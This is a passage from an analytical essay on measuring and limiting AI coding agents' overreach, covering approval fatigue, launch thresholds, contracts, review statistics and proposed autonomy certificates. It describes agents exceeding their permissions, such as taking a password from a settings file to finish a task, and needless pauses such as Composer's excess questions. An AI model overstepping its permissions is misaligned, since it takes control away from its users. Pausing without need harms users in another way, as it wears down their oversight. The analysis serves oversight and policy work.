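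If a company sets a target for safety alone, the most likely side effect is needless pauses, like Composer's excess questions. Too many prompts cause approval fatigue, in which users approve requests without checking them. An agent that pauses before 95% of hazardous actions, but shows a hundred harmless prompts for each hazardous one, may therefore protect its users less than an agent that pauses before 80% and shows only a few harmless prompts for each.

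### What would make a company act on them?

OpenAI intends to measure some of this. Its advertisement for a *Data Scientist, Cybersecurity* includes defining metrics for agents' behaviour, such as "sensitive actions" and "access patterns". The role also includes measuring false positives, blocked actions and approval delays, so the company apparently means to track both overreach and the disruption caused by preventing it. The advertisement for a Codex data scientist listed neither, so on its own it probably understates what OpenAI plans to measure. But the cybersecurity role mainly serves the security teams, and the advertisement doesn't indicate whether a bad result could stop a launch that the Codex team wanted.

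A launch threshold would settle that question in advance. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from trial to real use, with higher minimums for more autonomous agents. Anthropic already runs Siren on new models before their release, and OpenAI has promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, but neither company appears to have published a maximum rate of overreach for releasing a coding agent. Without a published limit, a company can decide after seeing the results that a higher rate is acceptable, and outsiders can't tell whether commercial pressure influenced the decision.

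Customers could write limits on agents into their contracts and be compensated for breaches, much as buyers of cloud services receive credits when the service is down for too long. Large businesses have the bargaining power to demand such terms, but unauthorised access is harder to prove than downtime. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, only 8% of respondents said that AI agents never exceed their intended permissions, and 16% were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents. Customers can't claim compensation for breaches they don't detect, so a useful contract would have to give them complete logs of what the agent did and define what counted as authorised.

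Anyone can see who reviewed a pull request on an open GitHub project, so Amplifying can compare agents without relying much on their sellers. In its latest count, a human had reviewed 79.5% of GitHub Copilot's merged pull requests and 32% of Codex's. Outsiders can't see unauthorised actions in the same way, because sellers and their customers keep the records. Companies would also have to agree on definitions before anyone could compare their figures. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds no agreed criteria for judging systems that limit agents' permissions. It recommends reporting wrongly refused actions and the burden on users as well as the share of attacks prevented.

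An outside body could certify how much autonomy an agent may have. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from an operator who directs all the work to an observer who can only watch and switch the agent off. It proposes "autonomy certificates", still only a proposal, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with evidence of how it behaves, and a government agency, a nonprofit such as METR or a private company would test it and issue the certificate. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent's model, prompts, tools or environment changed.

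The proposed test wouldn't reveal overreach. An examiner first gives the agent tasks to finish without help, then allows more and more help from a user until the agent reaches a required success rate. An agent that succeeds alone gets the highest level of autonomy. The test measures how much help an agent needs, but not whether it asks for help when it should or stays within its permissions. An agent that took a password from a settings file and finished alone would get the same rating as one that finished properly. Feng and colleagues insist that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability, but this test comes close to measuring capability. A certifier could correct this by adding tasks that an agent can finish only by overreaching, and requiring the agent to stop.

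Renewal would be harder to fix because Cursor has released new versions of Composer every five hours. A certifier would have to approve a range of versions at once, or Cursor would have to release them less often. Running an automatic test for overreach on each update could in principle keep updates within the certified range. Cursor already tests every new version for lost coding ability before deploying it, and could add a limit on unauthorised actions to the same test.
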